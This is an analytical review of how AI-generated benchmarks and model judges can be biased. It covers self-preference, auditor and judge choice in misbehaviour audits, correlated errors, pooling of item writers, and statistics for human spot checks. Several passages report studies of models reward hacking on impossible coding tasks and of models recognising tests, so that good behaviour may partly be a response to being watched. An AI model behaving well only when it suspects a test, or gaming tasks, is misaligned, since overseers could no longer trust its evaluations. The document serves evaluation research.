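Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and found that results depended heavily on which model played the user. One target was a Claude model instructed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. It scored only about 1 point higher than the normal version on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher when the other models did. Because all the targets were Claude models, the experiment can't show whether a model tests models from its own family more or less stringently than others.

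An evaluator's settings can also change the results, even when the model stays the same. Bloom's test of self-preferential bias measures whether a model unfairly chooses options that favour itself. Changing how much the evaluator reasoned considerably altered the order of four Claude models, although Sonnet 4.5 always showed the least bias. The evaluator is told which model it is testing, because otherwise it couldn't recognise a choice that favours that model. When Opus 4.1 evaluated Opus 4.1, it therefore had the same information that raised judges' scores in Chae and colleagues' labelling experiment. That experiment concerned the quality of creative work, so the effect on ratings of misbehaviour could be different, but the risk is especially awkward in a test of self-preference.

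Soon after Petri's release, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its judges often shared an underlying model with the models being tested and could inherit biases, such as a preference for certain styles. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used a more varied set of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target with 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall.

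Averaging over three judges makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't remove favouritism towards all three families. Suppose each judge scores its own developer's models 0.03 too favourably on the 0-to-1 scale. After averaging, Claude, GPT and Gemini models each gain 0.01, while Grok gains nothing. The auditors came from only two developers, which also made the two top models. That could easily be a coincidence, since both companies make strong models. Separate scores for each auditor and judge would help to show whether it is, but the published charts show averages.

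The report also shows that models can recognise a test. Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led Claude models to say they were being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47%. Recent Claude models still said this much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. Some of their good behaviour may therefore be a response to the test, regardless of which model judged it.

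### What happens when the auditor or judge changes

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri with two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so Grok audited itself in one of the four pairings. The judges were three models from other families. In one set of tests, the target was a coding agent with an impossible task, and the judges scored it from 1 to 10 for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround.

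The Grok auditor produced average scores of 4.8 and 3.9 for the two targets, while the GPT auditor's scores were near the minimum for both. Grok was effective against DeepSeek as well as against itself, so most of this gap looks like a difference between the auditors, not an effect of a model auditing itself. The GPT auditor's scores were too low to properly compare auditing the same model with auditing a different one, and each pairing had only 20 conversations.

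The context given to the auditor mattered at least as much. When the researchers gave it a real codebase for inspiration, Grok's averages fell to 1.3 and 1.8. When they gave it records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. So a difference of a few points between two published audits may be due to a paragraph in the auditor's instructions.

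Refusals also limit the choice of models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to carry out many of the audits about harmful requests, so Slater and colleagues left it out of that analysis. They first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge but replaced it because it refused too often. Test builders who want an auditor from another family may have to use one with weaker safeguards.

Changing only the judge has produced more reassuring results. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, some developed with Bloom and Petri. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and claims start-up experience when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge, and two Claude models ranked highest.

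To check for favouritism, Petrova and Burden had three judges score about 450 of the transcripts. Claude models led the others by 0.34 points out of 5 with the Claude judge, 0.39 with GPT-5.2 and 0.35 with Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 was much stricter overall, but no stricter with Claude models than with the rest. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, the researchers estimated the remaining bias at 0.01 points.

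This is good evidence that Claude's lead doesn't depend on a Claude judge, but the sample may not represent the whole test. In the full results, the three Claude models lead the other 21 by about 0.9 points on average, so the checked transcripts must have come from a more even mix of models or scenarios. More importantly, the judges' agreement can't show whether the scenarios or criteria happened to suit Claude models. Testing for that requires a second set of scenarios from a different writer, as in RankJudge.

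Two other studies of behaviour also found little favouritism among judges. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which examines whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them, tested judges from seven companies for partiality to their own company and found no statistically significant effect for any of them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) excludes models' judgements of themselves from its main results. Including them changed the verdict in 6 of 318 runs and left the ranking unchanged. This result reflects the method more than the judges, because each verdict was the median of up to four judgements, and one lenient judge barely moves a median.

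### When there is no correct answer

Agreement between judges would be more reassuring if there were a correct result to compare it with, as there is for a mathematics problem. There is no such result for how often a model flatters its users, because the rate depends on which users, which conversations and what counts as flattery. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Bloom.

As a partial solution, the researchers used system prompts to give Claude models ten unusual habits, then checked whether Bloom gave these versions higher scores than the normal ones. It did so for nine. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the normal model promoted itself about as often. This is a useful check that Bloom can detect an obvious habit, but it doesn't test whether Bloom can measure the small differences between developers that a published ranking depends on.

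Human ratings are the other obvious standard, and they don't always agree with judges' ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-ratings with ratings by judge models and by people. The 25 models rated themselves on 300 statements about their own behaviour, 30 times each, and then gave 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated the replies on five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. No judge rated models from its own developer.

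| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

(The figures are correlations across the 25 models.)

The judges' ratings of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, match the models' self-reports much better than the human ratings do. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against judges would think it worked fairly well. Self-preference in the usual sense can't explain the match, because judges weren't allowed to rate models from their own developer. Differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain it either. Perhaps training gives many models a similar idea of what a helpful assistant is, which shapes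 how they rate both themselves and others.

The finding is only suggestive. It appears on one trait out of five, and on the other four neither judges nor people clearly agreed with the self-reports. The difference between the judges' 0.53 and the human raters' 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, which is not corrected for examining several traits. Human ratings were noisier because people saw far fewer replies, but correcting for noise raises 0.18 only to 0.26, about half the judges' figure. Contreras could not rule out that all three measures reflect one common trait.

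Verbosity is a more concrete example of how judges can differ from people. The judges' verbosity ratings followed the number of words in a reply very closely (0.87), while the human ratings followed it only moderately (0.44). People apparently didn't regard every long answer as wordy. All three judges could therefore agree about a model's verbosity while mostly measuring the length of its replies.

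A judge model and human raters can give similar scores but disagree about what a model did wrong. In Petrova and Burden's test, the Claude judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores on 50 conversations. The judge and the human raters also marked the failures they saw, from a list written for each scenario. Agreement between their choices was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Unclear criteria or the rating form may account for some of this. Even so, a high correlation between scores is poor evidence that the judge identified the same failures as people did.

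## Using other model families to write and judge

When one model writes a test, takes it and grades the answers, the obvious repair is to bring in other models. Test builders do this in four main ways, and each repairs only part of the process:

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it can import |
|---|---|---|
| One family writes and another judges | The link between writing and judging | The new judge's own preferences, while the writer keeps its advantage |
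| No judge grades its relatives | Favouritism in judging | Differences in strictness between panels |
| Several models write items for one pool | Topics, style and wrong keys that suit a single writer | A small advantage for every writer over models that wrote nothing, and mistakes the writers share |
| Another model rewords the questions or redoes the key | The writer's style, or its wrong keys | An advantage for the model that does the rewording or re-keying |

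In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues measured a style effect of about 0.02 for a model that rewords the questions and a wrong-key effect of about 0.09 for one that supplies the key. A second test-taker that redoes the key could therefore gain most of the advantage that the first one loses.

None of the four remedies changes the validity filter. If a difficulty filter relies on one model, that model's score still drops, no matter which models write and judge.

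### Changing the writer's family

When RankJudge replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 as the writer, the advantage moved from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the model family protects against circularity. They evaluated 59 systems that write reports from news articles in several languages. For each topic, a model reads relevant articles and writes questions with answers, and the pipeline merges duplicates and keeps the 20 most important. A report's score is the share of these questions that it answers correctly, according to an automatic judge.

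Ten of the 59 systems used Llama to run Crucible, a report writer that writes its own questions of this kind and collects sentences that answer them. When Llama also wrote the test questions, these ten systems formed a separate cluster with inflated scores. Kendall's tau between that ranking and one based on human-written questions was 0.32, meaning the two rankings ordered 34% of system pairs differently. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test questions instead, the cluster disappeared, tau rose to 0.73 and disagreement fell to 13%.

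Both versions took their questions from source documents, so using documents did not by itself prevent the problem. Llama still chose between duplicate wordings and removed implausible answers in the Claude version, so the circularity seems to arise mainly when a model decides what to ask.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Llama's questions were well formed but fitted the user's request less closely, so part of the difference may be due to Llama being a weaker writer. When people also did the scoring for the reference ranking, the Llama and Claude versions both reached a tau of 0.505, and Claude's was better only on a form of tau that gives more weight to the top systems (0.38 against 0.29).

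Li, Liu and colleagues expect that another inflated cluster would appear if Crucible ran on Claude. Claude was a safe choice because these particular competitors used Llama. To make that choice, a test builder has to know which models the competing systems use.

### Keeping relatives off the panel

Excluding a tested model and others in its family from the judges is easier to justify. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge favoured its own answers. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

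However, excluding judges related to the model they score often changes little. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) had a pool of models write test items, answer them and judge the answers. Dropping judges from the same company as the model being scored moved no score by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no ranking changed. Those rankings had only three models each, and most of the gaps were large. The ranking in CSWBench also stayed the same when a GPT judge no longer scored GPT models.

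Some panels show little favouritism. The three judges in *M-GATE* (2026), a translation test, were also among the models tested, but they scored their own output only 0.035 points higher than the other two judges did. Most of this gap came from the Google judge. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of leniency towards models from the judge's own family, except when the only judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

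Excluding related judges also creates a problem, because different models are then scored by different panels. Suppose judges X, Y and Z give equally good answers 8, 7 and 6 points. Without X, the model related to X gets (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5. Without Z, the model related to Z gets (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. The two models are equally good, but the one related to the strictest judge scores a full point higher. Evaluators can correct for this by estimating each judge's strictness from the scores it gives to a model unrelated to any of the judges.

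Removing a judge also changes close results at random. When Awuni and colleagues dropped one family from a balanced panel of four, between 2.2% and 13.4% of pairwise outcomes changed, depending on which family they dropped. A changed outcome is therefore weak evidence that the excluded judge was biased.

### Repairing the items one by one

Exclusion leaves the writer's advantage in place. Yuan and colleagues designed Silencer to reduce it, using several writers at once. Three of its steps repair individual items:

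- Shared attributes: Each writer proposes attributes for the questions, such as a topic, with possible values such as sports. Every writer then sees all the proposals and merges the good ones into its own list, so it no longer works only from topics that it thought of itself.
- Cross-paraphrasing: A writer chosen at random from the pool rewords each question without changing its meaning.
- Key calibration: All the writers answer the question. The original writer then compares their answers and reasoning with its own key and decides whether to change it.

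A fourth step combines the writers' sets into one test and gives some sets more weight than others. Self-bias fell as follows:

| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared attributes only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Key calibration only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
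| All three item repairs | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Item repairs and equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Item repairs and weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The item repairs reduce self-bias only a little. In mathematics, all three together remove a sixth of it. Wrong answer keys are the largest cause, but key calibration lowers the total by 0.010, while cross-paraphrasing lowers it by 0.013.

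Key calibration probably does so little because the original writer still decides the final key. By o3-mini's assessment, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so the number of wrong keys fell by only about an eighth. Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys became slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues also expected the keys that stayed wrong to match the writer's own mistakes less often. If that had happened much, self-bias in mathematics would have fallen further. Calibration worked better in language understanding, where it removed more than a quarter of the bias.

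Shared attributes have an even smaller effect in mathematics. An attribute fixes the topic, but the model writing the test still chooses the question, so it can avoid ones that are difficult for it.

In mathematics, the correlation between models' scores on the model-made and human-made tests also rose, from 0.786 to 0.837 with the item repairs, 0.922 with equal pooling and 0.939 with weighting. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens than the original pipeline.

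### Why pooling works so well

Pooling items from several writers mostly dilutes the bias. Suppose a writer gains g on its own items, measured as a share of the reference models' average score, and nothing on other writers' items. If T writers contribute equally to the test, the writer's gain on the whole test shrinks to g/T.

The way Yuan and colleagues measure self-bias makes it look smaller still, because the 16 candidates for the reference group include the writers. All T writers gain g/T, so the reference average rises by T/16 × g/T, or g/16. The measured self-bias should then be about

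g/T − g/16

With one writer, this is 15/16 of g. The item repairs leave a self-bias of 0.100 in mathematics, so g is about 0.107. The formula then predicts the pooled results almost exactly:

| Number of writers | Predicted from dilution | Measured with equal pooling | Measured with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
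| 6 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

The close match suggests that equal pooling does little beyond dilution. It doesn't make any item fairer.

The calculation also shows that pooling still disadvantages a model that wrote none of the test set. With seven writers, each writer keeps a gain of 0.107/7, or 0.015, over such a model. This is nearly twice the measured self-bias, because the measure compares writers partly with one another. If the reference average is 75%, the gain is about 1 point with seven writers and almost 3 points with three. Pooling is therefore fairly safe for comparing writers with similar self-biases, but less safe for comparing them with a model that wrote nothing. A writer with an unusually large self-bias also keeps a larger gain than the others.

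Test builders can remove the remaining bias by leaving the items each model wrote out of that model's score. Models would then be scored on different items, so the test builder would have to correct for differences in difficulty. Test builders can also use writers that don't take the test, but the strongest writers are often the models that people most want to compare.

### Weighting by agreement

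Silencer's final step gives less weight to sets that seem more biased. It starts with equal weights and computes every model's average score on the pool. It then correlates the models' scores on each writer's set with those averages and uses the correlations as the new weights. A set with a negative correlation gets almost no weight. Silencer repeats this until the weights stop changing, then draws items for the final test from each set in proportion to its weight.

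Yuan and colleagues compared weighting writers by agreement with the pool against two alternatives, weighting by the writer's accuracy and weighting against its apparent self-bias. Agreement tracked the true self-bias best, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.34 and 0.53 for the alternatives. But it needs enough writers to work. With three writers the correlation was only 0.45 and weighting barely helped, while with seven it was 0.95. When questions per subject rose from 50 to 200, self-bias stayed at about 0.021 with equal pooling but fell from 0.014 to 0.011 with weighting.

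The method uses the pool in place of a human-made test, so it gives more weight to sets that agree with the majority. If four of seven writers have learned the same false rule, their answer keys will give high scores to the same models, their sets will agree with the pool, and the three correct sets will lose weight.

Apartsin and Aperstein showed this kind of failure with judges. Weighting judges by agreement easily handled six extra ones that scored at random, because random scores don't agree with anything. But when five judges with a common error were combined with four competent ones, the five received all the weight and the ranking of models was reversed.

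No such majority seems to have dominated in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, since weighting brought the results closer to those from human-made tests. Someone who builds a test because no human-made one exists can't make that comparison.

### Models make the same mistakes

The less independently models fail, the more often a majority of them will share an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 349 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

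Checking an answer key with a second model won't catch every error, because the second model may make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose the writer puts 100 wrong answers in the key, and a model from another company answers the same questions. If the second model gets 40 of them wrong and gives the same wrong answer as the key in 60% of those cases, it confirms 24 of the 100 errors.

More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the 71-model leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer had a larger effect, about 7 points, and accuracy had a smaller one. Models with different names can also be closely related. One model from Google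 and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They also had the best model from each company grade other models against its own answers. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from their own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An outside judge that is weaker than the models it grades would therefore tend to hide the best model's lead.

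Some of the shared mistakes are faults in the official key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that every pair among 37 models shared wrong answers on MMLU-Pro more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same "wrong" option, and on six of these the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare among the 12,000 questions, so they can't explain most of the agreement, but they show that when nearly all models disagree with a key, there is good reason to check it. The more dangerous mistakes in a model-made test are those the key shares with the models, and these produce no disagreement.

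Test builders might do better to choose models based on how differently they write, rather than on which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's, and removed the part due to similar character frequencies. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten separate tests.

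Tieman and Markou's measure of shared failure is 0 when two models give the same wrong answer no more often than chance predicts, and its maximum is 1. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the most different text. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the furthest apart). The relationship between text similarity and shared failure was weak but had the same direction on all ten tests. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models with dissimilar text makes a better panel.

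### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of judges to nine models from seven families on four tasks. In three tasks, the models classified sentences or chose the more likely explanation of a situation, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

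| Task | Equivalent independent votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. The nine actual judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39).

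Model family also made little difference here. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, except for one unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another.

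People disagreed about some items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. The comparison with the best single judge is also a little unfair to panels, since nobody can identify that judge without trusted answers.

Newer and stronger judges may be even less independent. When Hossain and colleagues combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

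The mistakes of small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier judges. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three strong judges alone were right on 93.3%. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons (71.3% against 68.0%), where the strong judges had less of a lead. The number of independent votes is therefore a poor target by itself, because adding a weak judge can raise it and still lower accuracy.

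These figures measure shared errors, which are a different problem from self-preference. Averaging removes a bias when only one judge has it or when other judges have the opposite bias. In one of Apartsin and Aperstein's panels, for example, one judge tended to score long answers lower and another scored them higher, and the panel's average score was almost unrelated to length. Averaging also reduces the effect of a judge's self-preference, but it doesn't reduce a mistake that all the judges make. A mixed panel should therefore work better against self-preference than against wrong answer keys.

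Using judges from other model families can improve an answer key considerably. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked 12,726 machine-made labels for product descriptions, such as whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models from different families each judged every label with three different prompts. Together, these 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Varying the family helped somewhat more than varying the prompt. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

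The panel's majority disagreed with 1,416 labels, which experts then reviewed. The experts found that 946 of the labels were wrong, and the panel had proposed the right correction for 786 of those, or 83%. The other 470 labels were right, so letting the panel overwrite the answer key would have fixed 786 labels and introduced 470 errors, for a net gain of 316. The panel was much more useful for choosing which labels the experts should check.

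## What human spot checks catch and correct

Human experts made the final decisions on SynthAVE's disputed labels, and most test builders who rely on models have people check at least some of the work. Reviewing everything would use up much of the time that models save, so test builders often do spot checks, in which people review only a sample of the items or grades.

### Three separate checks

A reviewer can check whether an item is valid, whether its answer key is right, or whether a response received the right grade. An example in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows that an item can pass one of these checks and fail another. MT-Bench, a chatbot test, asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The item is valid because the question is clear and has one answer, but GPT-4 made a sign error when it wrote the key and gave the area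 as 0 instead of 3. A judge that follows the key will mark "3" wrong, and a reviewer who only compares the grade with the key will approve that grade. Of the 40 mathematics and reasoning keys that Krumdick and colleagues examined, 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

Reviewers often do only some of these checks. The crowdworkers in Perez and colleagues' study rated the relevance and labels of behavioural statements but did not grade any responses. In DevBench, reviewers judged whether each programming task was useful, realistic, hard enough and in the right category. Kumarappan and colleagues relied on running the code to check the hidden tests that serve as the answer key. A successful run shows that the reference solution passes the tests, but not that the tests fit the task.

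DevBench includes a human check of grades. Besides running the hidden tests, Kumarappan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each code completion from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness. Three people scored 450 of the completions, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average human scores. In 50 cases the judge was more than two points off. It scored 31 completions too high, 19 because it overlooked a subtle bug and 12 because it rewarded unrequested code. It scored the other 19 too low, mostly because it marked them down for short documentation.

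A good overall correlation can hide a failure that affects one tested model. None of Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions passed the hidden tests, and their similarity to the reference solutions was zero, which suggests that the output was missing or unusable. Yet the judge gave them an average score of 9.26. If the 450 human-scored completions were spread evenly, only about eight were this model's C# completions.

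Two people can also disagree about a grade without either being wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many rating criteria allow several reasonable readings. The usual check compares the judge with a single "gold" rating per item, so a judge can lose marks for a defensible grade. Asking reviewers to list every grade they consider acceptable would at least separate these cases from real errors.

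### Why sound items can make an unfair test

If a model leaves its weak topics out of a test, reviewers could check every question, answer key and grade and find nothing wrong, because they see only the questions the model wrote.

Reviewers can catch large gaps if they have an independent plan of what the test should cover and count the items under each heading. Smaller gaps are much harder to see. For example, a set of probability questions may look complete even though the model that wrote it left out the one kind of problem it usually gets wrong.

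RankJudge shows that item-by-item review reveals little about self-preference. Tang and colleagues reviewed 120 pairs and called a pair noisy if it didn't match its intended labels, for instance because it contained a second flaw, and ambiguous if its flaw fitted more than one category. These verdicts described single pairs, so they didn't show that the test favoured GPT-5.5. Only the second set, which Opus 4.7 wrote, revealed that.

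To find such an advantage, test builders need to give the same test-takers a comparison set from people or other models. That set also has to be fairly large. Suppose the model that wrote one set and another model both score around 75% on each of two 200-question sets. Each of the four scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the writer's lead on its own set minus its lead on the other has a standard error of about 6. An 8-point difference between the leads could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions per set, the standard error of that difference falls to 2.7 points. In practice it will be somewhat smaller, because models tend to fail on the same questions and part of the noise cancels.

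### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of the items is faulty, a random sample of n items contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Someone who checks 100 items and finds no faults can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%, but a test of 1,000 items could still contain nearly 30 faulty ones. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, they would have to check about 300 items and find no faults.

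The limits are much wider for a single writer's items. If reviewers check 25 items from each of six writers and find nothing wrong with one writer's items, that writer's fault rate could still be 11%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half and find no faults in 100 items, the true rate could still be about 6%.

A spot check also repairs only the items in the sample. Tang and colleagues found problems in 17 of the 120 pairs they reviewed. At that rate, the 583 pairs they didn't review would contain about 83 more problem pairs. They dropped 34 of the hardest pairs, but even if all 34 were faulty, about 50 problem pairs would remain in the published test of 652.

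Reviewers can find more faults per hour by checking the pairs most likely to have them, which in RankJudge are the hardest ones. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the hardest pairs have more faults by training a small model separately on each of three difficulty bands, with the same number of pairs from each, and testing it on pairs that the reviewers had found clean. Training on the easiest 60% of pairs gave more than twice the score of training on the hardest 20%. Wrong labels among the hardest pairs would explain this, but a small model may also learn less from hard examples, so the human review is better evidence that faults are more common there.

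A targeted sample can't be used to estimate how many faults the whole test contains, because it is chosen to include more than its share of them. Checking only the hard items also misses errors in the answer key that most models share, because the models' answers match the key and the items look easy.

### High agreement and low agreement in one audit

Zheng and colleagues had two people review 150 BenchBench items, 25 from each of six writers. Both reviewers completed their ratings for 146 items. They agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw 97.3% of the time, and at least one of them flagged 5 items (3.4%). But Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

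Both figures are correct. Agreement of 97.3% means that the reviewers disagreed on 4 of the 146 items. Since they flagged 5 items between them, they must have agreed on only one flaw. Alpha compares the disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Only 6 of the reviewers' 292 judgements were flags. Shuffling those flags at random among the judgements would produce about 5.9 disagreements on average, and the reviewers actually disagreed on 4 items, so alpha is 1 − 4/5.9, or 0.32. The 97.3% agreement comes almost entirely from items that neither reviewer flagged, so a reviewer who never flagged anything would also have agreed with a careful colleague on nearly every item.

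For a test builder, the low alpha matters more, because the purpose of the audit is to find flaws. The small overlap also suggests that the reviewers missed some. Suppose each reviewer flagged three items, with one in common. If they notice flaws independently and never flag a sound item, this suggests that each finds about a third of the flaws. The best estimate of the total is then 3 × 3 / 1 = 9 flawed items, although they flagged only 5 between them. This estimate is very rough because it depends on an overlap of one item, and some of the flags may have been mistakes.

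The reviewers also rated each item from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and they agreed even less on these ratings. Alpha was 0.02 for whether the key was correct, −0.43 for whether the question was solvable and −0.88 for ambiguity. Negative values can arise when reviewers use the scale differently. If one reviewer gave every item a 5 and the other gave every item a 4, alpha would be close to −1, even though both thought every item was good. Zheng and colleagues sensibly rely on the fatal flaws instead, but the audit therefore provides little evidence about how many keys are wrong.

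The sample also can't be used to rank the models that wrote the items, because chance could easily produce the differences between them. Reviewers flagged two of 25 items by Qwen, two of 25 by Llama, one of 24 by Gemini, and none by the other three models. The sample deliberately mixed items of different quality, so the overall rate of 3.4% is not an estimate of the rate in the finished test. It included no items by Claude, so it can't show whether faulty questions caused Claude's low score on its own items.

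### A review that removed tasks

DevBench's reviewers examined every task that had passed the automatic checks, rather than a sample. Of 2,052 candidates, 89 failed to run properly and 41 were too similar to existing tests. Two blinded reviewers assessed each of the remaining 1,922, and a third helped settle disagreements. They rejected 122, or 6%.

DevBench's reviewers rejected items for textbook-like code (32% of rejections), overly simple tasks (28%), unrealistic handling of unusual cases (23%) and belonging in another category (17%). None of these faults is a wrong answer key. The rejection rate is not comparable with BenchBench's 3.4%, because DevBench's reviewers applied a stricter standard of realism, while BenchBench's were looking for items that didn't work at all.

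Agreement looks much better here. The reviewers' first decisions matched in 91% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) But these figures don't fit the number of rejections. They imply 50% agreement by chance, which normally happens when reviewers reject about half of the items. If they had rejected 6%, agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only about 0.24.

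The agreement figures may come from an earlier round with many more rejections, because Kumarappan and colleagues also mention that they regenerated rejected tasks and reviewed them again. Either way, a kappa of 0.82 is weak evidence that the reviewers agreed on which 122 tasks to remove. Readers can do this check for any audit that publishes its raw agreement, kappa and rejection rate.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

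A human-graded sample can do more than reveal that a judge is biased. It can correct the judge's scores without anyone knowing what causes the bias. The judge grades all of a model's responses, people grade a random sample of them, and the corrected score is

judge's average + average of (human grade − judge's grade) over the sample

Prediction-powered inference uses human grades on a sample of responses to correct a judge model's scores. Suppose the judge gives two models 82% and 74%. People grade 200 responses from each and find that the judge overstates the first model's score by 6 points and the second's by 1 point. The corrected scores are 76% and 73%, so the first model's lead shrinks from 8 points to 3.

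The evaluator has to calculate the correction separately for each test-taker, because the error from self-preference differs between them. Averaging the two corrections would take 3.5 points off both scores and leave the lead at 8 points.

The corrected 3-point lead is also uncertain. If the differences between human and judge grades have a standard deviation of 0.4, each correction has a standard error of 0.4/√200, or 2.8 points, and the lead has a standard error of 4 points. (With grades of right or wrong, a standard deviation of 0.4 means the judge disagrees with people about 16% of the time.) The second model could well be better. People would have to grade about 1,400 responses per model to reduce the standard error to half the lead.

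*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, using how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. These rates also have to be specific to the test-taker. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of other models' wrong answers, but 50% of its own wrong answers. If it answers 70% of questions correctly, it gives itself 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. Correcting this score with the error rates for other models gives (81.5 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 82%. The correction would be exact for another model, but here it moves the score slightly further from the true 70%.

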